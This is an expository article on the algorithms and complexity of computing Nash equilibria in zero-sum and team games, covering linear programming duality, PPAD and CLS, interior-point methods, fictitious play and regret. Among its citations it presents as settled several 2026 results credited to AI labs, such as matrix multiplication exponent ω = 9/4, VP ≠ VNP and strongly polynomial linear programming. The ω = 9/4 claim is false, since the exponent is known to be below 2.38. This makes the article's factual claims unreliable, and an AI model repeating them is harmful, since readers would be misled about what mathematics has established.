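# Computing Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games and team games: algorithms and complexity

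## Games, equilibria and measures of difficulty

A Nash equilibrium of a game is a choice of strategy for each player such that no player can gain by changing only their own. Computing one is a central problem of algorithmic game theory. When two players have exactly opposed interests, a computer can find an equilibrium quickly, even in large games. The problem becomes much harder when each side is a team whose members share a goal but cannot privately share what they know, as in bridge. Between 1992 and 2026, researchers worked out how much harder. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, June 2026) settled a large part of this question by proving that finding an equilibrium with two players on each team is as hard as finding one in a game with no restriction on the players' interests.

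### Matrix games

The simplest description of a two-player game is a table. One player, Row, picks a row while the other, Column, simultaneously picks a column, and the cell where they cross holds the payoffs. In a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single number per cell is enough. The entry in row i and column j of the payoff matrix A is the amount Column pays Row. Rock–paper–scissors is a 3-by-3 matrix with 0 on the diagonal and 1 or −1 everywhere else. When the two players' payoffs have no fixed relation, the game is general-sum and needs two matrices, hence the older name "bimatrix game".

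A pure strategy is a single row or column. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies, written as a vector x of row probabilities or a vector y of column probabilities. If Row plays x and Column independently plays y, Row's expected payoff is xᵀAy, the sum over all cells of the cell's payoff times the probability that it is played.

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against the opponents' strategies. At least one best response is always pure, because a mixed strategy's payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of the pure strategies it mixes, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. So to see whether a player can improve, it is enough to check that player's pure strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many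 players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. In the equilibrium of rock–paper–scissors, both players choose each action with probability 1/3.

Algorithms often find an ε-approximate equilibrium rather than an exact one, meaning that no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. Because the significance of ε depends on the scale of the payoffs, work on approximation usually puts all payoffs between 0 and 1. On that scale, every pair of strategies is a 1-approximate equilibrium.

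For two-player zero-sum games there is a handier measure, the gap:

gap(x, y) = max over x′ of x′ᵀAy − min over y′ of xᵀAy′

The first term is the most Row could earn against y, and the second is what x would earn if Column responded perfectly to it. The difference is the sum of the two players' possible gains from switching. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly at an equilibrium. A gap of at most ε therefore guarantees an ε-approximate equilibrium, but an ε-approximate equilibrium can have a gap as large as 2ε.

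The gap is also the exploitability of x plus that of y, where a strategy's exploitability is how much an opponent playing a best response gains over the equilibrium payoff. The equilibrium payoff cancels in the sum, so a program can compute the gap without knowing that payoff. Suppose Row always plays rock and Column mixes evenly. Every row earns 0 against Column, so Row's best response earns 0. Column's best reply to rock is paper, which gives Row −1. The gap is the difference, 1, and all of it is Row's exploitability, even though Row breaks even against Column's current strategy. For games with more players, *A Survey of Decision Making in Adversarial Games* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2022) uses the sum of every player's possible gain, called NashConv.

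### Why "play an equilibrium" is good advice for two players only

A game can have many equilibria, but in a two-player zero-sum game they all give the same payoffs. Write u(x, y) = xᵀAy for Row's payoff, and suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. Row cannot gain at (x, y) by switching to x′, so u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y). Column, who minimizes u, cannot gain at (x′, y′) by switching to y, so u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′). Hence u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y′). Swapping the two equilibria in this argument gives the opposite inequality, so all these quantities are equal.

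Both equilibria therefore pay the same amount, the value of the game. The cross pair (x′, y) is an equilibrium too: x′ earns as much against y as the best response x does, and y holds x′ to as little as y′ does. Row can pick any equilibrium strategy without asking which one Column has in mind, and no play by Column can push Row below the value. (That the two sides' guarantees always meet at one number is von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928.)

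With three players, none of this holds. In the matching game, two team members and an adversary each pick 0 or 1 without seeing the other picks. The team gets 1 from the adversary if all three picks agree and 0 otherwise. Giving each member half of the payoff makes this a three-player zero-sum game. It has exactly three equilibria. In the first, both members pick 0 and the adversary picks 1. The team gets 0, but neither member can gain by switching alone, because the two members would then disagree. The second is the same with 0 and 1 swapped. In the third, each player picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, and all three picks agree with probability 1/4.

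The team's payoffs in these equilibria are 0, 0 and 1/4. Combining strategies from different equilibria may not give an equilibrium. If one member follows the equilibrium in which the team picks 0 and the other follows the one in which it picks 1, the team gets nothing whatever the adversary does, and one of the members could gain by switching to match the adversary. The members therefore need to know which equilibrium to play, and a member who guesses differently from a partner loses by it. This is why the literature on teams has its own solution concepts, starting with the team maxmin equilibrium, which gives the team the best payoff it can guarantee when its members randomize independently.

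### Game trees, memory and teams

Poker and bridge unfold over many moves, so they are naturally described as trees. Each node is a position, each branch is a move by a player or by chance (such as dealing a card), and each leaf gives the payoffs. To represent hidden cards, we group a player's nodes into information sets, each containing positions that the player cannot tell apart when choosing a move. The player must act the same way at every node in an information set. A pure strategy names one action for every information set, so a player with 20 information sets and two actions at each has 1,048,576 pure strategies. This growth makes it impractical to write any game of interest as a matrix.

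This can be avoided for players with perfect recall, who never forget what they knew or did. Formally, a player's history at a node is the ordered list of that player's own information sets and actions on the path to the node, and perfect recall requires all nodes in the same information set to have the same history. The strategies of such a player can be described in the sequence form, whose size is linear in the size of the game tree.

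Perfect recall also makes two ways of randomizing equivalent. A player can draw a complete plan before the game starts, which is a mixed strategy, or draw an action separately at each information set as play reaches it, which is a behavioral strategy. Both can produce the same probabilities of reaching each leaf.

A team is a set of players with one shared payoff. Viewed as a single player, a team can lack perfect recall even when every member has it. Zhang, Farina and Sandholm (2023) show this in *Team Belief DAG* with a small signalling game. Chance makes a move. The first team member sees it and picks one of two signals, and the second sees the signal but not the move. Each member has perfect recall, but the team as one player knows the chance move when it signals and has forgotten it by its next decision. If the members could talk privately during play, the team would be one player with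 perfect recall and the sequence form would apply. Without private communication, the team as one player usually lacks perfect recall, and its strategies have no compact description in general unless P = NP.

The two ways of randomizing are also not equivalent. In the matching game, a team that draws a joint plan can choose "both 0" or "both 1" with equal probability. Two members tossing separate coins cannot do this, because they will disagree half the time. The two main solution concepts for teams, the team maxmin equilibrium and its correlated version, differ in whether the team may draw a joint plan.

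### P, NP and problems that always have a solution

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Problems with such algorithms form the class P, and "efficient" in this field almost always means polynomial-time. NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, whether or not it can find them that quickly. For example, it is easy to check that a timetable has no clashes, even though finding such a timetable may be hard.

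Most researchers think P and NP differ, but nobody had proved it when Maier (2026) reviewed the question in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* on November 25, 2026. Two days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, recalls that the field has regarded this analogue as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

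Outright proofs of hardness are scarce, so complexity theorists compare problems using reductions. A reduction from problem R to problem S consists of two fast translations, one that turns any instance of R into an instance of S and one that turns any solution of that S-instance back into a solution of the original. A fast algorithm for S then gives one for R. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. Complete problems are therefore the hardest in their class, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in the class.

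An NP-complete problem does not necessarily need fully exponential time. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm for the standard NP-complete problem, satisfying a logical formula on n variables, and the exponent in its running time grows more slowly than n. This result refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, long a common working assumption, but the algorithm is still far from polynomial.

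Finding a Nash equilibrium is almost certainly not NP-complete, because an equilibrium always exists. Suppose satisfiability did reduce to finding one. A formula with no satisfying assignment would still map to a game with an equilibrium, and translating that equilibrium back would yield the answer "no solution". The equilibrium would then be a short, checkable certificate that the formula is unsatisfiable, and hardly anyone believes that all unsatisfiable formulas have such certificates. The same reasoning applies to every search problem whose solutions always exist and are easy to check, but it does not show that these problems are easy to solve. Theorists therefore classify them by the argument that guarantees a solution.

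PPAD is the class of problems that always have a solution and reduce to the following one. A directed graph has 2ⁿ vertices, each with at most one edge in and one edge out, so it consists of separate paths and cycles. Given the start of one path, the task is to find another endpoint, which must exist because that path ends somewhere. The input describes the graph only through two small circuits that compute the next and the previous vertex, and following the path may take exponentially many steps. The Lemke–Howson algorithm for two-player general-sum games follows such a path, and its structure led Christos Papadimitriou to define the class.

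PLS (polynomial local search) rests on a different argument. Every candidate solution has a cost and a small neighbourhood in which to look for a cheaper one. Costs cannot fall forever, so some candidate has no cheaper neighbour, and the task is to find one. A team with no opponent fits this mould, with the sign reversed: each time a member switches to a better action the shared payoff rises, until nobody can improve it alone. (If the whole payoff table is in the input one can simply pick the best cell. The search is hard only when a short formula stands in for an enormous table.)

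Daskalakis and Papadimitriou introduced CLS, continuous local search, in 2011 for problems that seemed to have the structure of both PPAD and PLS. In a CLS problem, a continuous function assigns a value to each point in a continuous region such as a cube, and a continuous map proposes the next point. The task is to find a point where the map does not lower the value by more than ε. They conjectured that CLS was strictly smaller than the overlap of PPAD and PLS. Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues disproved this in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020) by showing that CLS = PPAD ∩ PLS.

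Their proof starts from an artificial problem in which one is given a PPAD instance and a PLS instance and must solve either. They encode the pair as a smooth function on the unit square, drawing the PPAD graph as sloping paths across it. Where an upward and a downward path meet, an unwanted flat spot is unavoidable, so they put a labyrinth there, built from the PLS instance, so that finding the flat spot means solving that instance. Every point where gradient descent, the method of repeatedly stepping downhill, stops on this function then gives a solution to one of the two instances. Finding such a point is therefore as hard as any problem in PPAD ∩ PLS.

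The result also implies that a polynomial-time algorithm for a CLS-complete problem would, given any PPAD instance and any PLS instance, solve at least one of the two. Most researchers doubt that such an algorithm exists, though the evidence is weaker than for NP-complete problems. The hardness proof of Fearnley and colleagues requires ε to be exponentially small, because plain gradient descent solves their problem in polynomial time when ε shrinks only like a power of 1/n.

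### General-sum games

Linear programming finds equilibria of two-player zero-sum games in polynomial time. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) describes a historical parallel that for decades gave reason to hope the same was possible for general-sum games. Von Neumann proved that zero-sum games have equilibria, and Nash proved it for general games. The simplex algorithm solved zero-sum games in finitely many steps, and the Lemke–Howson algorithm later did the same for general two-player games. Both algorithms turned out to take exponential time in the worst case. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan found a polynomial-time algorithm for linear programs, and therefore for zero-sum games. By analogy, one might have expected a polynomial-time algorithm for general two-player games around the turn of the century.

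Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players. Two pairs of researchers independently extended this to three players, and Chen and colleagues then proved it for two. The original reduction starts from a discrete version of Brouwer's fixed point theorem, by which a continuous map from a disc to itself must leave some point fixed. The probabilities in the players' mixed strategies represent the values in a circuit that computes the map, and the equilibrium conditions make each gate work correctly. Any equilibrium of the resulting game gives a fixed point. For three or more players the theorem has to be about approximate equilibria, because Nash found three-player games with whole-number payoffs whose only equilibria involve irrational probabilities.

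Chen and colleagues proved that the two-player problem stays PPAD-complete even for approximate equilibria when ε shrinks like any fixed power of 1/n, where n is the number of actions. For constant ε, an algorithm of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta takes about n^(log n/ε²) steps, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, put the best polynomial-time guarantee for two players at ε ≈ 0.3095, with payoffs between 0 and 1. They also prove that for every constant ε below 1, some fixed number of players makes the problem need more than polynomial time, assuming that the path problem behind PPAD takes nearly exponential time. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not contradict this assumption, because the assumption as usually stated already allows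 for speedups of the size found.

Finding a Nash equilibrium in a three-player zero-sum game is at least as hard as finding one in a two-player general-sum game. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who has a single action and receives minus the sum of the other two payoffs. The new player has no choice to make, so the equilibria stay the same. Finding even approximate equilibria in two-player general-sum games is PPAD-complete.

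Adding a player does not settle the complexity of team games, however, because the first two players in that construction still have separate payoffs, while a game between two teams has only one payoff function and its negative. According to Anagnostides and colleagues, this extra structure is why the reductions for general-sum games do not carry over and why the complexity of equilibria between teams stayed open for so long.

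## Matrix games as linear programs, from 1928 to 2026

Suppose Row has to announce a mixed strategy before Column moves. Column will answer with whichever column is worst for Row, so Row should choose x to make the smallest entry of xᵀA as large as possible. If Column has to announce first, Column should choose y to make the largest entry of Ay as small as possible. Announcing first cannot help, so Row's best guarantee is at most Column's best cap. In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, that the two are always equal:

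max over x of min over y of xᵀAy = min over y of max over x of xᵀAy

The common number is the value of the game. Either player can therefore reveal an optimal mixed strategy in advance and lose nothing, as long as the random draw stays secret. This may not hold for pure strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who announces "rock" will lose to paper.

### Row's problem and Column's problem

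A linear program maximizes or minimizes a linear function of some variables, subject to linear equations and inequalities. Row's problem becomes one if we add a variable v for the guaranteed payoff:

maximize v subject to (xᵀA)ⱼ ≥ v for every column j, x₁ + … + xₘ = 1 and x ≥ 0

In the matrix game [[2, −1], [−1, 1]], Row wins 2 if both players choose their first action, wins 1 if both choose their second, and loses 1 otherwise. If Row plays the first action with probability p, the expected payoff is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 against the first column and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p against the second. Row can guarantee only the lower of these. One rises with p and the other falls, so the lower one peaks where they cross, at p = 2/5, and the payoff there is 1/5. The matrix is symmetric, so the same calculation shows that Column can limit Row to 1/5 by also playing the first action with probability 2/5.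 Row plays the first action less than half the time, even though it can win 2, because Column would respond to any higher frequency by always playing the second column.

We can also use Column's probabilities to prove that Row cannot do better. Multiplying Row's first constraint, 2x₁ − x₂ ≥ v, by 2/5 and the second, −x₁ + x₂ ≥ v, by 3/5, then adding them, gives (x₁ + x₂)/5 ≥ v. Since x₁ + x₂ = 1, v ≤ 1/5.

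This works for any matrix. Weights y on the column constraints, non-negative and adding up to 1, give v ≤ xᵀAy. Since xᵀAy is an average of the entries of Ay, v is at most the largest of them. Finding the weights that give the lowest bound is itself a linear program, called the dual:

minimize w subject to (Ay)ᵢ ≤ w for every row i, y₁ + … + yₙ = 1 and y ≥ 0

This is Column's problem. By the strong duality theorem, if a linear program has an optimal solution, so does its dual, and the two optimal values are equal. Row's program always has an optimal solution, because any x is allowed with a low enough v and v can never exceed the largest payoff. The minimax theorem follows. For any x and y, the lowest possible w minus the highest possible v is the gap defined earlier, so solving both programs gives strategies with zero gap, which certifies that they are optimal.

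For games, strong duality has a short geometric proof. Fix a number t. Each mixed strategy x for Row gives a list of payoffs, one per column, and these lists form a bounded convex set P. Let Q be the set of lists with every entry at least t. If P and Q meet, Row can guarantee t. If they do not, a hyperplane strictly separates them, and its coefficients give a vector y. Because Q is unbounded in every positive direction, y has no negative entries, so we can scale it to sum to 1. If Column plays y, every x earns less than t. For each t, then, either Row can guarantee t or Column can hold Row below t, so the two sides of the minimax equation are equal.

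Small games do not need a linear program. For a 2-by-2 matrix [[a, b], [c, d]] in which both players mix, the value is (ad − bc)/(a + d − b − c), here (2 − 1)/5. Lloyd Shapley and Roger Snow showed in 1950 that every matrix game has an equilibrium that can be found by solving linear equations on a square submatrix. However, the right submatrix is not known in advance, and a 10-by-10 game has 184,755 square submatrices.

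### From linear programs back to games

George Dantzig, who devised the simplex algorithm in 1947, described linear programming to von Neumann that autumn. By Dantzig's later account, von Neumann immediately recognized his own theory of games in it and conjectured that the two were equivalent. Dantzig published the converse reduction, from linear programs to games, in 1951.

Start from the program "minimize cᵀx subject to Mx ≥ b and x ≥ 0", whose dual is "maximize bᵀy subject to Mᵀy ≤ c and y ≥ 0". In Dantzig's game both players have the same actions: one for each dual variable in y, one for each variable in x, and one extra action, which Row plays with probability t. The payoffs to Row are, in blocks:

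| | y | x | extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| **y** | 0 | −M | b |
| **x** | Mᵀ | 0 | −c |
| **extra** | −bᵀ | cᵀ | 0 |

Swapping the players only changes the sign of every payoff, so the value is 0. An optimal strategy (y, x, t) earns at least 0 in every column, which gives Mx ≥ tb, Mᵀy ≤ tc and bᵀy ≥ cᵀx. If t is positive, x/t and y/t are feasible solutions of the program and its dual. The third inequality makes both optimal, because bᵀy never exceeds cᵀx for feasible x and y. For example, "minimize x subject to x ≥ 1" becomes rock–paper–scissors. Its equilibrium puts 1/3 on each action, so x/t = 1, which is the optimum.

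The reduction fails when t = 0, as Dantzig noted. For example, suppose two programs have nothing to minimize, and one has the constraint 0·x ≥ −1, which every x satisfies, while the other has 0·x ≥ 1, which no x satisfies. In both resulting games, always playing the x action is an optimal strategy with t = 0. An algorithm can therefore solve the game by returning this strategy without showing whether the program has a solution.

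Ilan Adler closed the gap in 2013. When the data are whole numbers, the following construction works. The constraints of both programs and the inequality bᵀy ≥ cᵀx form one system, Cz ≥ d with z ≥ 0, whose solutions are exactly the optimal pairs. If the system has a solution, it has one whose entries add up to at most K, a number we can compute from the data using Cramer's rule. In the game, Row picks a variable j or a dummy, Column picks an inequality i, and the payoff to Row is K·Cᵢⱼ − dᵢ, or −dᵢ for the dummy. If Row plays the variables with probabilities p, the expected payoff against inequality i is the slack that z = Kp leaves in it. The value of the game is therefore non-negative if and only if the program has an optimal solution, in which case any optimal strategy for Row gives an optimal pair z = Kp.

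About ten years after Adler, Benjamin Brooks and Philip Reny constructed, for any linear program, a game in which every equilibrium either gives an optimal solution or certifies that none exists. Bernhard von Stengel extended Dantzig's game to do the same. Matrix games and linear programs are therefore equally hard, so a faster algorithm for games would also give a faster one for linear programs in general.

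### Simplex, ellipsoids and interior points

The constraints of a linear program define a polyhedron. If the polyhedron has corners, as it does here, and an optimum exists, some corner attains it. The simplex algorithm moves along edges from corner to corner, improving the objective. In the 2-by-2 game, the feasible pairs (p, v) lie on or below two lines. Starting at p = 0, where the guarantee v is −1, the algorithm reaches the optimum, where the lines cross, in one step.

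Simplex is fast in practice, but in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty built squashed n-dimensional cubes on which Dantzig's rule for choosing edges visits all 2ⁿ corners. The optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that better rules cannot make the plain version of simplex polynomial in the worst case, because OpenAI's refutation of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in November 2026 gives polyhedra on which even the shortest path along edges can be longer than any polynomial bound.

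Khachiyan's ellipsoid method of 1979 encloses the solutions in a large ellipsoid and tests its centre, rather than searching the corners. If the centre violates a constraint, the method discards the half of the ellipsoid on the wrong side, wraps a smaller ellipsoid around the rest, and repeats. Each step shrinks the volume by a factor that depends only on the number of variables. Khachiyan loosened the constraints very slightly so that any solution region has at least a certain volume. Once the ellipsoid is smaller than that, there is no solution. Dantzig told the journal *Science*, "I feel stupid that I didn't see it", according to a retrospective from the operations-research society INFORMS (2026).

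Interior-point methods, which Narendra Karmarkar introduced in 1984, approach the optimum through the inside of the polyhedron. The most common kind adds a penalty that becomes infinite at the boundary. Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2026) describe the standard form in *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity*. For each μ > 0, the point that minimizes ⟨c, x⟩ − μ·Σ log xᵢ under the equality constraints lies on a curve called the central path. As μ falls to 0, this point approaches an optimal solution. The algorithm repeatedly reduces μ by a constant factor, then solves a system of linear equations to find a step back toward the curve.

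Both methods are weakly polynomial, meaning that they run in polynomial time but take more steps as the number of digits in the input grows. The ellipsoid has to shrink to a size that depends on the number of digits, and μ has to fall until rounding is sure to give the exact answer. The number of arithmetic steps needed to enumerate square submatrices doesn't depend on the number of digits, but it grows exponentially with the size of the game.

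### A strongly polynomial algorithm

A strongly polynomial algorithm has neither defect. Its number of arithmetic steps is polynomial in how many numbers the input has, whatever their length. Dadush and colleagues add that, on an ordinary computer, the intermediate numbers must also stay of polynomial length. Without this condition, an algorithm could square a number n times, producing about 2ⁿ digits while counting only n steps. In 1998, Stephen Smale put the search for a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming on his list of problems for the next century.

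The question was open only for games with long payoffs. If all payoffs are 0, 1 or −1, the number of digits is about the number of cells, so the ellipsoid method is already fast enough. Earlier partial results gave little help with long payoffs. In 1986 Éva Tardos found an algorithm whose number of steps depends only on the constraint matrix, not on the right-hand sides or the objective. Stephen Vavasis and Yinyu Ye later achieved something similar with an interior-point method. But in Row's program the right-hand sides and the objective consist of zeros and ones, and the payoffs are in the constraint matrix, which neither result could handle in general.

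Successive points of a path-following interior-point method form a chain of straight segments near the central path, one segment per iteration. Xavier Allamigeon and colleagues had found families of linear programs in which every such chain needs exponentially many segments, and Dadush and colleagues conclude that no path-following method can be strongly polynomial. More encouragingly, *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (Natura, February 2026) proved that short walks between corners exist if the walk may also leave the edges and move in a wider set of directions, called circuits. With m equality constraints, O(m² log m) steps are enough. However, the proof builds the walk from a known destination, which for a linear program is the optimal solution one is trying to find.

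On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released the preprint *Strongly polynomial linear programming*, which gives a strongly polynomial algorithm. Its number of arithmetic steps is at most a polynomial in the numbers of variables and constraints, regardless of how many digits the input numbers have. A refutation of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture came out the same day, and Gil Kalai (2026) reported both four days later in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. The two results address what Huiberts counts as the two big open problems in optimization.

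One construction in the preprint is a search for "extremal prices", which Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026) adapted for games on graphs in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*. The algorithm must find d prices, each close to its own hidden target number. It proposes a list of prices and is told whether each one is "too low" or "too high". Only the answer for the price furthest from its target is reliable, and the algorithm does not know which price that is. Ordinary binary search on each price fails because the other answers may be wrong.

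In Lu and colleagues' version, the algorithm keeps a pool of "experts", each with some wealth and a guess at a few targets. Each round, it proposes the prices that minimize the experts' total wealth-weighted payoff. Experts gain or lose wealth according to the answers, but total wealth cannot grow. If the search ended far from some target, the experts with correct guesses would own more than the total wealth, which is impossible, so the search must succeed. The pool is far too large to list because it contains every possible guess, but experts that have behaved alike have equal wealth, so the algorithm can store them in a polynomial number of groups.

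Partly reliable answers of this kind arise naturally from maps that always bring two lists closer together, measured by their largest difference in any one place. Such a map leaves exactly one list unchanged. When the map is applied to any other list, the entry furthest from its value in the unchanged list must move toward that value, while the other entries may move either way. A method using extremal prices finds the unchanged list to any required accuracy in time polynomial in d and the number of digits.

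The remaining difficulty is the length of the numbers. Lu and colleagues address it with a 1987 idea of András Frank and Tardos, which replaces a list of long numbers with short whole numbers that give the same outcome in every comparison the algorithm needs. The length of the short numbers depends only on the size of the problem.

For a matrix game with m rows and n columns, OpenAI's algorithm computes an exact equilibrium in a number of arithmetic steps polynomial in m and n, regardless of the payoffs' bit length. Because matrix games and linear programs are equivalent, a strongly polynomial algorithm for games would also have settled Smale's problem. The result will probably not soon change how people solve games, because Lu and colleagues' analysis of their price search allows up to about d⁶⁰ proposals, and practical solvers use fixed-precision numbers anyway.

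### Matrix multiplication and the fastest exact methods

Interior-point methods are still the fastest in theory, and their running time depends on the number of digits of accuracy required. For a program with n variables and about as many constraints, the textbook version takes about √n steps to improve the accuracy by a constant factor. Each step solves a linear system, which takes about as many operations as multiplying two n-by-n matrices. If that multiplication takes n^ω operations, each constant-factor improvement takes about n^(ω+1/2) operations.

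Cohen, Lee and Song (2018), in *Solving Linear Programs in the Current Matrix Multiplication Time*, removed most of the extra √n. Between steps, the linear system changes only in n weights, most of which barely move, so their algorithm keeps the old inverse and updates it only for the weights that have changed significantly. An update involving k weights is needed only about 1/√k as often as a small one, so a full recomputation is needed about once in √n steps. *A Deterministic Linear Program Solver in Current Matrix Multiplication Time* (2019) does the same without randomness.

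The running time of Cohen and colleagues has three terms:

n^ω + n^(2.5−α/2) + n^(2+1/6), times log(n/δ)

Here δ is the accuracy, and α is the largest exponent for which multiplying an n-by-n matrix by an n-by-n^α matrix takes about n² operations. The digits affect the running time through the logarithm, because an exact answer requires δ small enough for rounding.

In 2018 the best known ω was about 2.37, and the first term, whose exponent is ω, dominated. OpenAI published a method with exponent 9/4 in October 2026 and proved in November that no method does better, so ω = 9/4. The third term, with exponent about 2.17, will therefore always be smaller than the first. *Faster Dynamic Matrix Inverse for Faster LPs* (2020) lowers the exponent to 2 + 1/18 if ω = 2 and α = 1, but we now know that ω is not 2.

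The middle term exceeds n^(9/4) unless α is at least 1/2. With α at about 0.31, the value Cohen and colleagues used, it is roughly n^2.345, so their theorem does not by itself give an exponent of 9/4. However, Song and Zhang (2026), who use ω ≤ 9/4 in *A Matrix Lee–Sidford Barrier and Faster Semidefinite Programming*, state that linear programs with n variables and O(n) constraints can be solved in matrix multiplication time. They cite a 2026 paper by Song alongside the older ones. On that basis, the best exponent for an n-by-n matrix game is 9/4. Just reading the payoffs takes n² operations, so for n = 10,000 n^(9/4) is 10 times larger, before logarithms and constants, which are very large for fast matrix multiplication.

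Games in which one player has far more actions than the other can take even less computation relative to their size. Yin Tat Lee and Aaron Sidford designed a penalty for which the number of interior-point steps grows with the square root of the smaller dimension, regardless of the larger one. Song and Zhang note that this led to nearly linear running times for programs with far more constraints than variables. A game in which Row has a hundred actions and Column has ten million gives such a program.

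All these methods need the whole matrix, and every interior-point step requires solving a linear system that becomes dense even when most payoffs are zero. For very large games, people usually settle for an approximate equilibrium, which iterative methods can reach by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector.

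## Solving matrix games by repeated play, from 1951

A program can find an approximate equilibrium by playing the game against itself for many rounds and adjusting both strategies as it goes. Each round requires two matrix-vector products: Ay, which gives the payoff of every row against Column's current strategy y, and xᵀA, which gives the payoff of every column against Row's current strategy x. Methods differ mainly in how many rounds they need to bring the gap below a chosen ε.

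### Fictitious play

George Brown of the RAND Corporation published the earliest such method, fictitious play, in 1951. In every round, each player treats the frequencies of the opponent's past actions as a mixed strategy and plays a best response to it. (The later double oracle method also relies on best responses, but solves a small game exactly at each step.)

*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) analyses two players who use this method in rock–paper–scissors, open with rock, and break ties in favour of rock, then paper. Both play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on, with each run two rounds longer than the last. After 900 rounds, each has played rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times. The best reply to that mixture earns 20/900 per round, so the average strategies have a gap of 40/900, about 0.044.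 At the end of every scissors run, the gap is exactly 4/(3√t), where t is the number of rounds so far.

Julia Robinson proved, also in 1951, that the gap of the average strategies goes to zero in every matrix game. Her proof is by induction on the size of the matrix. Each action has a score, the total payoff it would have earned against the opponent's past play, and the proof divides play into long blocks. If every row and column is a best response at some point in a block, no action can end the block far behind the highest-scoring one, because scores change by at most a constant per round. The gap times the number of rounds is then at most a constant times the length of the block, however long play has lasted. If some row or column is never a best response during the block, the players are in effect playing a smaller game, and by induction this product rises by only a small fraction of the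 block's length.

Unrolling the induction gives a bound on the gap of order t^(−1/(m+n−2)) for m rows and n columns. For a 10-by-10 game the exponent is −1/18, so halving the bound takes 2¹⁸ = 262,144 times as many rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate is t^(−1/2) in all games, as it is in rock–paper–scissors.

*A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) refuted the version of the conjecture that lets players break ties as they like. Its game is the n-by-n identity matrix, in which Row wins 1 by matching Column's action. Row therefore plays Column's most frequent action, and Column plays Row's least frequent one. With three actions, the construction starts when Row has played all three equally often. Row then repeats one action while Column plays the other two until its three counts are equal. Next, both players play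 a slow two-action game on those other two actions until Row's counts are equal again. Each pass adds the two-action game's whole accumulated gap to that of the larger game. Repeating this gives a convergence rate of t^(−1/3), and nesting the construction n − 2 times gives t^(−1/n).

That result depends on how ties are broken. Jacob Abernethy, Kevin Lai and Andre Wibisono proved in 2021 that a fixed order of preference among tied actions restores the rate t^(−1/2) on the same matrices. This left open whether Karlin was right about play in which ties are not broken adversarially.

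He was not. Wang found a 10-by-10 game where the gap after t rounds is of order t^(−1/3) and no ties occur after the first round. The game contains three coupled copies of rock–paper–scissors. In phase k, the players stay in one copy for about k² rounds, until the payoffs between copies push the next copy's scores above the current copy's. Each phase raises the top score by about k, as if play had started afresh. After k phases, about k³ rounds have passed and the top score is about k², so the gap is about 1/k, or t^(−1/3).

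Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, extended this to every exponent. For each k ≥ 2 they built a game with (k+1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks only like t^(−1/k) and every best response after a prescribed first move is unique. A rate of t^(−1/4) takes 20 actions, and t^(−1/8) takes 76. They checked the construction in the proof language Lean. So no fixed power of t bounds the convergence rate of fictitious play in all games, even without ties. With n actions, these games reach only about t^(−1/√n), and it is still open whether n actions are enough for a rate as slow as t^(−1/n) without ties.

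If a game has many equilibria, the average strategies can keep moving among them instead of converging to one, even as the gap goes to zero. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) gives games in which this happens under every tie-breaking rule.

### Low regret for both players gives an equilibrium

Fictitious play can do badly against an opponent who anticipates it. Suppose the player has two actions, and in every round the opponent makes the one the player is about to choose worth 0 and the other worth 1. After T rounds the player has earned nothing, although playing one of the two actions every round would have earned at least T/2.

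Regret measures this kind of failure. Over T rounds, a player's regret is the total payoff of the best fixed strategy in hindsight minus the total the player actually received. If Row plays x₁, …, x_T and Column plays y₁, …, y_T, the two regrets are:

Row's regret = max over x of Σ xᵀAyₜ − Σ xₜᵀAyₜ

Column's regret = Σ xₜᵀAyₜ − min over y of Σ xₜᵀAy

Write x̄ and ȳ for the two average strategies. When we add the regrets, the payoffs actually received cancel. The sum of xᵀAyₜ over all rounds is T·xᵀAȳ, and the sum of xₜᵀAy is T·x̄ᵀAy. Hence

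Row's regret + Column's regret = T · (max over x of xᵀAȳ − min over y of x̄ᵀAy) = T · gap(x̄, ȳ)

So if each player's regret is at most R, the average strategies have a gap of at most 2R/T. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published this link between regret and equilibrium in 1999. The link is an equation, so a small gap also implies that the two regrets have a small sum.

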